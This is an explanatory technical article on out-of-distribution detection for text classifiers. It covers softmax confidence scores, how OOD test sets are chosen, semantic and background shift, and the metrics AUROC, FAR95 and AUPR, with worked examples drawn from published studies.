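# Out-of-distribution detection in text classifiers, and why older models did worse than chance

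## What it means for a text classifier to detect unfamiliar input

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed list of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying writing that falls outside what the classifier was meant to sort. An ordinary classifier can't do this because it assigns one of its categories to every input. For example, a classifier built to label film reviews "positive" or "negative" will also apply one of those labels to a newsgroup post asking which oil to put in an old motorcycle, although the post expresses no opinion. It will also return a number that looks like a degree of certainty.

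In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2, a collection of short film reviews by experts. They then gave the classifiers texts from other sources, including 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts on topics such as computer hardware, motorcycles and space.

Most language software relies on the closed-world assumption that the texts it receives in use will come from the same distribution as its training data. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, note that this assumption often fails in practice. Developers can train a dialogue system on only a finite list of requests, but users may type anything. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant that receives a request for meal vouchers.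 The same paper excludes cases like the motorcycle post from its tests, on the grounds that users usually know what a system is for and seldom send it material meant for a different task. That is a fair objection to treating the motorcycle post as typical, but the post is still a useful example because neither label fits it.

In-distribution text comes from the same source as the classifier's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) text comes from a different source or belongs to a class that the training never covered. The training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y is one of K known labels, and the pairs follow some distribution P(X, Y). Lang and colleagues add a label K+1 at test time for all unknown categories; the system should label texts from the K known classes correctly and answer K+1 for the rest. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* defines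 the task more broadly, as deciding whether a new text was drawn from the training distribution. The two definitions give different results when a film-review classifier receives a restaurant review. The review is OOD under the second definition because it comes from a different source, but it belongs to a known class under the first because "positive" and "negative" still apply to it.

Neither definition specifies where a distribution ends. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers get around this by convention, counting the held-out test portion of the training dataset as in-distribution and choosing or constructing another dataset to represent everything else. Detection results therefore measure how well a detector tells those particular datasets apart.

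Related fields study much the same problem under other names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes open-set recognition as usually training a model on some of the classes in a dataset and testing it on all of them. It describes novelty detection as the extreme case, with one known class, and anomaly detection as allowing some abnormal examples in the training set. Researchers use the terms loosely and often interchangeably.

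### Generalizing, detecting outsiders, detecting errors

A classifier generalizes when it correctly labels text that differs from its training data. A film-review classifier trained on short expert reviews should also handle long amateur ones, and perhaps restaurant reviews, because people praise food and films in many of the same words. In one test in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a classifier trained on SST-2 correctly labeled 93.8% of film reviews and 94.4% of Yelp business reviews. A detector that flagged the Yelp reviews would be right that they came from a different source, but it would discard labels that are mostly correct.

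Error detection, unlike OOD detection, aims to identify when the classifier's label is wrong, wherever the text came from. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated the two as separate problems but used the same method for both. Many errors occur on familiar text. The simplest classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on SST-2 was 80.6% accurate on test reviews from the same collection, so it mislabelled almost one film review in five.

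The table shows how a perfect detector of each kind would handle five texts. A text counts as OOD here if it comes from a different source than the training data.

| Text given to the film-review classifier | Label returned | OOD detector | Error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded film review | right | accept | accept |
| Sarcastic film review | wrong | accept | flag |
| Restaurant review | right | flag | accept |
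| Restaurant review | wrong | flag | flag |
| Question about motorcycle oil | no right label exists | flag | flag |

The detectors give different results for the sarcastic film review and the correctly labelled restaurant review. Guérin and colleagues describe this difference using the in-distribution domain and the model's scope, which is the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Even a perfect OOD detector accepts familiar inputs outside the scope, so it lets the model's errors on them through, which matters where safety is at stake. It also rejects unfamiliar inputs inside the scope, discarding correct answers. When every OOD text belongs to a new class, the detector discards no correct answers, because the model cannot be right about any of those texts, but it still lets through errors on familiar inputs.

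Guérin and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to stop bad predictions should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, similarly object that much OOD research sets out to catch a classifier's failures but then measures how well outliers are detected, regardless of whether the classifier was right. They imagine showing a classifier that tells apes from bears an ape of a breed absent from its training set. People can disagree about whether that picture is an outlier, but not about whether the classifier called it an ape. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-based landing, still describes OOD detection as "at best, a rough proxy" for finding model errors.

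Another response is to keep both tasks and give each its own score. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts a prediction only if the input passes one threshold for being in-distribution and the predicted label passes another for being trustworthy. This seems the better way to think about text classifiers in service. The argument for error detection is strong if an operator only wants fewer wrong labels. But an operator may also want to know when a new kind of request begins to arrive, so that someone can write a category for it, and a count of errors does not separate new requests from old ones that the classifier handles badly.

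### From logits to an anomaly score

The simplest detector adds nothing to the classifier. The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a film review produces a logit of 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum, 9.04, gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The larger one is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which is what researchers usually mean by a classifier's confidence. They negate it to get an anomaly score, which is meant to be higher for OOD text, so the film review scores −0.82. If the motorcycle post produces logits of 0.3 and 0.1, its confidence is 0.55 and its anomaly score is −0.55. That is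 higher than −0.82, so a threshold between the two would flag the post and pass the review.

The arithmetic does not guarantee this order. If the post had logits of 3.0 and −1.0, its confidence would be 0.98, and this measure would rate it as more familiar than the film review.

With two labels, confidence can never fall below 0.5, because two probabilities that add up to 1 cannot both be less than half. If d is the larger logit minus the smaller, confidence equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which is 0.5 when d is zero and rises as d grows. For a sentiment classifier, a confidence of 0.5 means that "positive" and "negative" are tied. No value means "neither", and a rule that flagged texts with confidence below 0.4 would never flag anything. With K labels the minimum is 1/K, so the confidence of a classifier with twenty labels can go as low as 0.05.

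Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same 0.82 as 2.0 and 0.5, because the gap is 1.5 in both cases. Some alternatives to the MSP keep this size information.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline for later methods to beat, but warned that a softmax probability by itself is a misleading guide to how far one should trust a prediction. Because softmax uses exponentials, modest changes in the logits can change the probabilities substantially. With two classes, widening the gap between the logits from 1 to 3 raises the confidence from 0.73 to 0.95. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

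The detector uses only the order of the confidences. Suppose a classifier gives film reviews confidences around 0.99 and motorcycle posts confidences around 0.93. It is absurd to assign a 0.93 probability that "positive" is the right label for a question about engine oil, but the classifier is still an excellent detector because a cutoff at 0.96 separates the two groups. If we squared every confidence, or applied any other transformation that preserves the order, and moved the cutoff to match, the detector would flag exactly the same texts. A classifier can therefore be badly overconfident and still detect well, as long as its confidence is higher on familiar text than on unfamiliar text.

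In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no reason in principle to expect a classifier to be more confident on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. Confidence reflects how strongly the classifier favors one known label over the others, and they distinguish doubt about which label fits from doubt about whether the input belongs to any of the classes. Either kind of doubt can occur without the other. A lukewarm film review is in-distribution but may well get a confidence near 0.5. Their example of an unfamiliar input is a picture of an airplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs, which may label it with high confidence if the airplane happens to share some feature that separates cats from dogs. A film-review classifier could make the same mistake with a motorcycle post that calls an engine "beautiful" and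 a gearbox "superb", since those words also separate good film reviews from bad ones. In their view, no adjustment of the score can fix this in a classifier trained only on its own classes.

The case for the MSP was empirical. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed across a range of tasks that OOD inputs tended to get lower maximum probabilities than correctly classified familiar ones, and they offered this pattern as a starting point for further work. The objection is compatible with their observation, since it shows that mistakes are possible but not how common they are for a given classifier and kind of unfamiliar text.

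### How each model family turns a text into a vector

Softmax works the same way in every classifier discussed here, but the classifiers differ in what comes before it. Lang and colleagues split many detectors into two parts, an extractor that turns the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and a scoring function that turns the vector into an anomaly score. The encoder is the part of the network that produces the vector for a whole text. The logits depend on the text only through that vector, so if the encoder discards whatever distinguishes a newsgroup post from a film review, no score computed from the logits can recover it. Hendrycks and colleagues compared encoders from several families.

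The oldest representation is the bag of words, a vector with one position for each word in a fixed vocabulary. Each entry is the number of times that word occurs in the text. The vector doesn't record word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have identical vectors. It also doesn't record relations between words, so "film" and "movie" are as separate as any other two words.

Word vectors supply that connection. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe process a large body of text and give each word a vector, which is a short list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Motorcycle" can have a sensible vector even if no film review in the training set mentions one. A text becomes a sequence of word vectors, which an encoder reduces to a single vector. The simplest encoder averages them. If "dull", "slow" and "film" had the vectors (−0.9, 0.2), (−0.5, 0.4)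 and (0.2, 0.0), the text "dull slow film" would become (−0.4, 0.2), and so would the same three words in any other order.

Two other encoders use word order. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the text one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. The final summary can serve as the vector for the text. A ConvNet (convolutional network) slides small filters along the sequence and combines their responses. Each filter responds to certain patterns in a few adjacent words, such as a negation followed by an adjective. For classification, Hendrycks and colleagues passed the vector from any of these three encoders to a small additional network that produced the logits.

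BERT, a pretrained Transformer and the best-known of the models they tested, goes further. Each layer recomputes every word's vector using all the other words in the text, so "chain" gets one vector in a post about motorcycles and another in a complaint about a restaurant chain. BERT's developers first trained the entire network on a large body of general text. To make a sentiment classifier, a researcher adds an output layer and continues the training on labelled film reviews, a step known as fine-tuning. RoBERTa is a relative of BERT pretrained on more data, and DistilBERT is a smaller network distilled from BERT.

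Hendrycks and colleagues refer to the older classifiers as models without pretraining, but only the encoders lacked it. The word2vec and GloVe vectors were pretrained, and by the same paper's figures, GloVe's training text ran to roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), against roughly 3 billion for BERT. The LSTM and ConvNet encoders started untrained and learned to combine words only from the task's own examples, while the averaging encoder had nothing to learn. (The averaging classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier used for film reviews lacked even pretrained word vectors; its vectors started out random and were learned during training on the reviews.) When Hendrycks and colleagues used the MSP to detect unfamiliar text with both the older classifiers and fine-tuned pretrained Transformers, several of the older ones were more confident on unfamiliar text than on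 film reviews, and so did worse than chance. The Transformers beat chance on every test set.

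## Choosing the out-of-distribution test texts

A detector's results depend heavily on which unfamiliar texts a researcher tests it on. Nobody has a complete sample of the unexpected texts users will send, so researchers use substitutes. Lang and colleagues describe three ways to get them: take texts from another corpus, withhold some classes of one corpus during training, or have people write and label requests that fall outside the system's scope.

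Taking the test texts from another corpus requires the least work, because any two existing datasets make a test. Hendrycks and colleagues did this when they tested film-review classifiers on five other sources of text. Such a test shows whether a detector flags text that differs from the training data in subject, style, length and formatting all at once, but not which difference mattered. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) question the practical relevance of these benchmarks, arguing that most differences between two datasets have nothing to do with meaning, and that a useful test needs a difference in meaning that matters in a specified context.

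### Withholding classes

When a researcher trains on some classes of a corpus and tests on the rest, format and length stay roughly constant because all the texts come from the same source. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports an average length of 30 for the five news categories used in training and 29 for the 36 withheld.

These tests vary widely in difficulty. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran three, using the MSP as the score. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random OOD text gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution text, so 50% is chance. The AUROC was 75% with 15 newsgroups in training and 5 withheld. On Reuters news stories, it was 92% with six subjects in training and two withheld, and 95% with 40 in training and 12 withheld.

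The newsgroup classifier and the 40-subject Reuters classifier mislabelled almost the same share of familiar texts (7.3% and 7.6%), so accuracy does not explain the 20-point gap between their AUROCs. The classifiers also differed in design (word vectors for the newsgroups, bags of words for Reuters), so the texts may not be the whole cause. But overlap between subjects probably contributes. 20 Newsgroups has five groups on computing, and training texts from four of them would contain much of the vocabulary of the fifth.

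Baran et al. (2023) avoided that overlap in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* by withholding whole topics. They trained RoBERTa on the computing, politics or sports newsgroups and tested it on the other two topics, leaving out the "misc" category because its posts might overlap with other topics. The MSP reached an AUROC of 89.8% to 95.7%, though their stronger model presumably helped too.

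Texts from withheld classes are still an artificial test. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, object that these texts form a few coherent groups, quite distinct from the training classes, whereas users' unsupported requests are spread across many subjects.

### Collecting requests outside the scope

Larson and colleagues built the dataset now known as CLINC150 to supply such requests. An intent is the action a user wants, such as transferring money or changing the assistant's language. The dataset covers 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 training queries, 20 validation queries and 30 test queries, for a total of 22,500 queries. Another 1,200 queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing", match none of the intents, and 1,000 of these are for testing.

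Crowd workers wrote the queries. Some out-of-scope queries were failed attempts to write a request for one intent that ended up matching none of them. Others were responses to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt. Only about 69% of the responses to these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them. The team kept each worker's in-scope queries in a single split, and kept the queries from each out-of-scope prompt together too, so that near-copies wouldn't appear in both training and test data.

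BERT labelled 96.2% of the in-scope test queries correctly, but a threshold on its confidence caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. The best system in the main comparison, which was trained on 250 out-of-scope examples, caught 66%. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and found four related to banking and none related to credit cards. A bank's assistant, however, will get many banking requests that it doesn't support. To imitate those requests, the researchers withheld five of CLINC150's 15 banking intents, choosing ones that resembled the ten they kept. For example, they withheld "bill due" and kept "bill balance".

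With five training examples per intent, RoBERTa detected 97.0% of CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries but only 78.4% of the withheld banking queries, at the same in-scope accuracy of 83.8%. Shared vocabulary was only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version trained on more examples, blanking out the words that the confused intents had most in common. One "bill due" query was left with little besides "what day" and "my water", but RoBERTa still assigned it to "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84. Since the withheld intents were harder to detect here than the purpose-written queries, Larson and colleagues' objection to withheld classes applies more to careless choices of class than to the method.

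### Semantic shift and background shift

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He sort OOD texts by how they differ from the training data, which a text's origin alone doesn't determine. They divide the features of a text into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which don't. Semantic shift is a change in the semantic features. The clearest case is a text from a class the classifier never learned, like the meal-voucher request to the flight-booking assistant. Background shift is a change in style, genre or domain where the same labels still apply. Their example is a move from film reviews to book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise but "book" replaces "movie".

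The division predicts which detector should work where. By Bayes' rule, and assuming the two kinds of feature are independent,

p(label | text) ∝ p(semantic features | label) × p × p(label)

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels. The word "book" is as common in praise as in complaint, so its appearance would not change an ideal classifier's confidence. A language model fine-tuned on the training texts scores how predictable the whole text is, including the background. Real features don't separate this neatly. For example, "cheap" is criticism when it describes a film's special effects but praise when it describes a restaurant. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the division is a simplification.

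They tested the prediction on 14 pairs of datasets. They took confidence scores from RoBERTa and predictability scores from GPT-2, a language model of similar size. For semantic shift, they withheld classes from HuffPost news and from DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia texts. For background shift, they used three sets of reviews (SST-2, IMDB's longer amateur film reviews, and Yelp) and three sets of sentence pairs (SNLI, MNLI and RTE), in which the classifier decides whether one sentence implies the other. All figures below are percentages.

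| Training data | OOD texts | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, language model | Accuracy on familiar / OOD texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Semantic shift** | | | | |
| News, 5 classes | other 36 classes | 78.9 | 60.2 | – |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | other 10 classes | 88.8 | 75.4 | – |
| **Background shift** | | | | |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 66.2 | 97.9 | 93.8 / 92.0 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5 | 98.7 | 93.8 / 94.4 |
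| IMDB | SST-2 | 82.6 | 96.9 | 95.5 / 89.2 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 67.1 | 77.9 | 95.5 / 95.4 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 85.9 | 98.9 | 98.2 / 88.9 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 61.8 | 86.6 | 98.2 / 93.2 |
| SNLI | RTE | 78.7 | 94.6 | 90.1 / 67.5 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 75.6 | 96.7 | 90.1 / 77.9 |
| RTE | SNLI | 45.1 | 81.2 | 75.1 / 82.0 |
| RTE | MNLI | 55.5 | 81.4 | 75.1 / 77.3 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 56.1 | 75.7 | 84.8 / 80.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | 76.5 | 68.0 | 84.8 / 76.5 |

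Confidence did better on both semantic pairs, and the language model did better on every background pair except MNLI against RTE. The evidence on semantic shift is limited because it rests on only two pairs, and on DBPedia the language model does better by another measure, wrongly flagging fewer familiar texts at a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD texts.

The result for RTE against SNLI is below chance, even though RoBERTa is a pretrained Transformer. The classifier was more accurate on SNLI than on its own test texts, so higher confidence there was justified. Arora and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained on one genre of MNLI, such as fiction or travel writing, and tested on another. Across 20 such pairs, confidence had an AUROC between 45.3% and 59.2%, while accuracy dropped little.

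Neither background shift nor semantic shift is harder to detect in general. Hendrycks and Gimpel's simple averaging classifier, trained on IMDB, detected two background shifts well, with an AUROC of 95% against product reviews and 94% against snippets by professional film critics. The cancellation holds for an ideal classifier, but a real one can lose confidence when the vocabulary changes. With images, *Generalized ODIN* (2020) found semantic shift harder to detect. Results can also differ widely for the same pair of datasets. For RoBERTa trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp, Baran and colleagues report 75.7% and Arora and colleagues report 57.5%. The two teams used different training schedules and test samples, and the gap is far larger than the variation between Baran and colleagues' own repeated runs.

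Both detectors did badly on most challenge data, which researchers design to expose a model's known weaknesses. One such set, HANS, contains sentence pairs that share most of their words although the first does not imply the second. A classifier that has learned to treat shared words as a sign of implication will be confidently wrong. On HANS, confidence had an AUROC of 55.0%, while the language model, which responded to the unusual templates, reached 98.3%. But on challenge data that repeated "and true is true" five times in each example, the language model fell to 19.6%, because repetition makes text more predictable. On pairs built from antonyms, which also repeat most of their words, it scored 4.5%, which means it nearly always ranked them as more typical than in-distribution text. Confidence stayed near chance on these last two sets, at 51.6% and 55.3%.

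Another challenge set consists of IMDB reviews that people edited just enough to reverse their sentiment. Detection using the classifier's confidence scored 63.7%, and detection using the language model scored 53.5%. Whether either method should flag these reviews is debatable, since they are still film reviews with correct labels. The reason to flag them is that the classifier may misclassify them, which is a matter for error detection rather than out-of-distribution detection.

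### Should a sentiment classifier flag a restaurant review?

One argument against flagging Yelp reviews is that it would discard labels the SST-2 classifier mostly gets right. Lang and colleagues treat semantic shift as the target of detection and leave changes of domain to the study of generalization. Ahmed and Courville's argument from context also supports leaving the reviews unflagged, because this classifier is only supposed to distinguish "positive" from "negative". On this view, the classifier's 57.5% AUROC against Yelp is not a failure.

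One reason to flag such text is that an operator rarely has correct labels for new text, and so can't know in advance whether accuracy will hold. In the table, the SNLI classifier lost 22.6 points on RTE, and the Yelp classifier lost 9.3 on SST-2, although their labels still applied. Arora and colleagues suggest training models to work across domains where background shift dominates, but they prefer caution in fields such as healthcare, where a wrong prediction does more harm. A simpler reason is that the new text may be irrelevant to the operator's purpose. For example, a studio counting opinions of its new film does not want restaurant reviews in the total, however well the classifier labels them.

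Whether restaurant reviews count as out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on how the operator uses the classifier's output. If only the label matters, the reviews belong in a test of accuracy, and a detector that flags many of them should get a lower score. If the source of the text also matters, they are proper OOD examples, and the classifier's confidence is a poor way to detect them.

### Surface differences between corpora

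Vocabulary alone is often enough to tell two corpora apart, so a detector can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what a text is about. Arora and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on part of each test set to distinguish the familiar texts from the OOD ones. Its AUROC was at least 96.7% on all 12 background pairs but only 72.0% on the news pair. RoBERTa's confidence did better on the news pair, even though RoBERTa had not been trained on any of the withheld classes.

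The length of the test texts is easy to overlook, but it may affect how well they are detected. In Baran and colleagues' data, IMDB reviews average 231 words, Yelp reviews 133 and SST-2 reviews fewer than 10. They trained RoBERTa on news headlines, which also average about 10 words, and the MSP had an AUROC of 96.6% against IMDB, 95.3% against Yelp and 84.2% against SST-2. The SST-2 reviews were the closest in length to the headlines and the hardest to detect, and Baran and colleagues suspect that their shortness was the cause.

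Text length can also mislead a detector. When Arora and colleagues scored texts by total probability, without averaging over words, a language model trained on IMDB had an AUROC near 0 against SST-2, because a sentence or two is nearly always more probable than a full paragraph. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) matched the lengths of texts in the two groups, and one score's AUROC on spam messages fell from 0.919 to 0.530.

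Formatting leaves clues as well. Newsgroup posts often open with header lines that give the sender and subject, and film reviews have no such lines. Larson and colleagues lower-cased every CLINC150 query and removed the final punctuation, so capitalized sentences added from elsewhere give a case-sensitive model such as RoBERTa a clue unrelated to scope.

Rare tokens also make a test easy. Baran and colleagues' headline classifier had an AUROC of 95.1% with the MSP when tested on texts in nine foreign languages. They also shuffled words within each familiar category to make nonsense headlines out of familiar words. On these, the MSP's AUROC was 59.0%, and the best of their eight methods reached only 67.6%.

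### A procedure for choosing test sets

1. Decide what will happen to a flagged text, and write down which kinds of text should be flagged as a result. Settle cases like the restaurant review here, before seeing any scores.
2. Collect real or purpose-written requests that the system doesn't support, including some from its own domain. Have someone who knows every category check them.
3. Withhold classes several times over. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) kept 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents and ran each setting five times. Add at least one split that withholds close neighbours of the classes that remain.
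4. Borrow another corpus only if users might plausibly send such text. Remove headers, make casing and punctuation consistent, and check how well length alone separates the two sets.
5. If the borrowed texts have valid labels, measure the classifier's accuracy on them as well as how often the detector flags them.
6. Report each test set separately. An average over easy and hard sets depends mostly on how many of each the researcher chose.

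## Measuring detection and finding the chance level

Three rates describe how well a detector sorts test texts at a given threshold. OOD text is the positive class, the one the detector is meant to find.

recall = OOD texts flagged / all OOD texts

false alarm rate = in-distribution texts flagged / all in-distribution texts

precision = OOD texts flagged / all texts flagged

Many papers use "true positive rate" (TPR) for recall and "false positive rate" (FPR) for the false alarm rate. Accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates because a detector can score well by always guessing the more common class, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. If one text in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

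Suppose a film-review classifier assigns confidences of 0.62, 0.88, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 to five film reviews, and 0.55, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.93 to four newsgroup posts. The detector flags the least confident texts first. From each row of the table to the next, the threshold loosens just enough to flag one more text.

| Flag confidences up to | Text this adds | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
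| 0.55 | post | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.62 | review | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.70 | post | 50% | 20% | 66.7% |
| 0.78 | post | 75% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.88 | review | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.93 | post | 100% | 40% | 66.7% |
| 0.95 | review | 100% | 60% | 57.1% |
| 0.97 | review | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.99 | review | 100% | 100% | 44.4% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis. The curve steps up each time the threshold reaches a post and right each time it reaches a review. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up to 100% recall before it moves right.

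### AUROC, FAR95 and AUPR

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. In terms of the anomaly scores of a random OOD text and a random in-distribution text, with half credit for ties,

AUROC = P(S_out > S_in) + ½ P(S_out = S_in)

The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a post and a review. The post with a confidence of 0.55 scores below all five reviews, the posts at 0.70 and 0.78 each score below four, and the post at 0.93 scores below three. That makes 16 correct pairs out of 20, or 80%. The area is also 80% because each review adds a strip one-fifth wide, whose height is the share of posts that score below that review. The strips add up to 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.80.

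FAR95 is the false alarm rate at the strictest threshold that catches at least 95% of the OOD texts, so lower is better. With only four posts, catching 95% means catching all four. The threshold has to rise to 0.93, which also flags two of the five reviews, so FAR95 is 40%. FPR90 is the same measure at 90% recall.

AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is average precision, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) writes as

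AUPR = Σ (R_j − R_{j−1}) P_j

where R_j and P_j are the recall and precision after the j-th distinct score. Recall rises only in the rows that add a post, by a quarter each time, so the sum is the average precision of those four rows: (1 + 0.667 + 0.75 + 0.667) / 4 = 77.1%.

### What a useless score would get

If the anomaly score contains no information about whether a text is OOD, OOD and in-distribution texts have the same score distribution. In a random pair with one text of each kind, either is equally likely to have the higher score, so AUROC is 50%, with ties split evenly.

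If a detector gives OOD and in-distribution texts the same distribution of scores, a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD texts will also flag 95% of the in-distribution texts. Chance for FAR95 is therefore 95%, and chance for FPR90 is 90%. A FAR95 of 80% is somewhat better than guessing, though it is easy to misread as worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports results consistent with these chance levels. On three kinds of artificial shift that its eight detectors could barely detect, mean AUROCs ran from 48.9% to 51.5%, and the corresponding error rates at a 95% setting were about 94% to 96%.

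For AUPR, write π for the share of OOD texts in the test set. Precision at any threshold is

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate]

A useless score has equal recall and false alarm rate at every threshold, so its precision is always π, the fraction of test texts that are OOD. The precision-recall curve is therefore flat, and the area under it (AUPR) is also π. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested with one OOD text for every five in-distribution texts, so the chance AUPR was 1/6, or 16.7%. Their film-review classifier, using the MSP, had an average AUPR of 22.9%, an AUROC of 61.6% and an FPR90 of 74.9%. Each is modestly better than chance for its metric, even though the figures differ widely.

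AUPR depends on π, so it changes with the proportions of the test set. If the example above contained five copies of every film review, AUROC would still be 80% and FAR95 would still be 40%, but AUPR would fall from 77.1% to 48.7% and its chance level from 44.4% to 13.8%. An AUPR reported without the test set's proportions is close to meaningless. Hendrycks and Gimpel sensibly printed the chance value beside every result.

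### When the metrics disagree

Two hypothetical detectors, both tested on 100 OOD texts and 500 in-distribution texts, show how much the metrics can differ. Detector A gives 90% of the OOD texts lower confidence than every in-distribution text, and the other 10% higher confidence than every in-distribution text. Detector B gives every OOD text higher confidence than the same 40% of in-distribution texts and lower confidence than the other 60%.

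| | AUROC | FAR95 | FPR90 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 100% | 0% | 91.6% |
| Detector B | 60% | 40% | 40% | 19.1% |
| Useless score | 50% | 95% | 90% | 16.7% |

Detector A's AUROC is 90% because a random OOD text has a 90% chance of coming from the group that ranks above every in-distribution text. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a scale, which they called debatable and imprecise, on which an AUROC of 90% or more is "excellent". But Detector A's FAR95 is 100%, which is worse than guessing. Catching 95% of OOD texts means catching half of the very confident ones, and any threshold that flags those also flags every in-distribution text. At 90% recall, the detector raises no false alarms.

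FAR95 depends on the OOD texts that the classifier labels most confidently. With 1,000 OOD texts, a detector may miss 50, so the text with the 51st-highest confidence sets the threshold, and it makes no difference how far below it the other 949 score. If slightly more than 5% of OOD texts get near-certain labels, FAR95 can approach 100% even though the score sorts the rest perfectly. In one test by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, a bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 63% but a FAR95 of 100%.

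"Worse than chance" can mean that AUROC is well below 50%. The score then contains information, but it ranks OOD and in-distribution texts in the wrong order for that test set. If AUROC is 20%, negating every score would make it 80%. An operator can't just negate the scores, because they would need labelled OOD texts to find out that the order is wrong, and the score may rank text from another source correctly.

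A FAR95 above 95% may reflect the same reversal or only the tail. Negating Detector A's scores would lower its AUROC to 10% but leave its FAR95 at 100%, because some OOD texts would still rank below everything familiar. So a FAR95 of 100% does not by itself show that a classifier is generally more confident on unfamiliar text. The AUROC for the same test set helps distinguish the two cases.

### Two meanings of FPR95

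Many papers make in-distribution examples the positive class. The 95% is then the share of in-distribution texts the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD text it accepts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defined the measure this way, as did the image benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

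This differs from FAR95, although both are often called FPR95. In the example with nine texts, accepting 95% of the reviews means accepting all five, including the one at 0.62. The detector can then flag only the post at 0.55 and lets the other three posts through, so this FPR95 is 75%, while FAR95 is 40%. The two measures rank the imaginary detectors in opposite order. Detector A has an excellent FPR95 of 10% because it misses only the tenth of OOD texts on which the classifier is overconfident. Detector B has an FPR95 of 100% because the 5% of familiar texts it may flag all have lower confidence scores than any OOD text.

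Chance is 95% under both conventions, so readers can't tell from a published number which one a paper used. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) labels the conventions FPR95_OOD and FPR95_ID, after the positive class, and notes that papers citing one another switch between them without saying so. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports the same inconsistency and adds that some papers never state the positive class.

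Recent papers still disagree about which errors FPR95 counts. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) and *What Information Matters?* (2026) both report it on network data, but the first counts OOD examples mistaken for in-distribution (ID) ones and the second counts the reverse. *GOLD* (2025) gives both meanings in a single paragraph. The medical-imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) treats OOD as positive but measures the false positive rate "when 95 % of the ID data is correctly classified". Read literally, that rate would be 5% for every detector, because the false positives would be the remaining ID examples.

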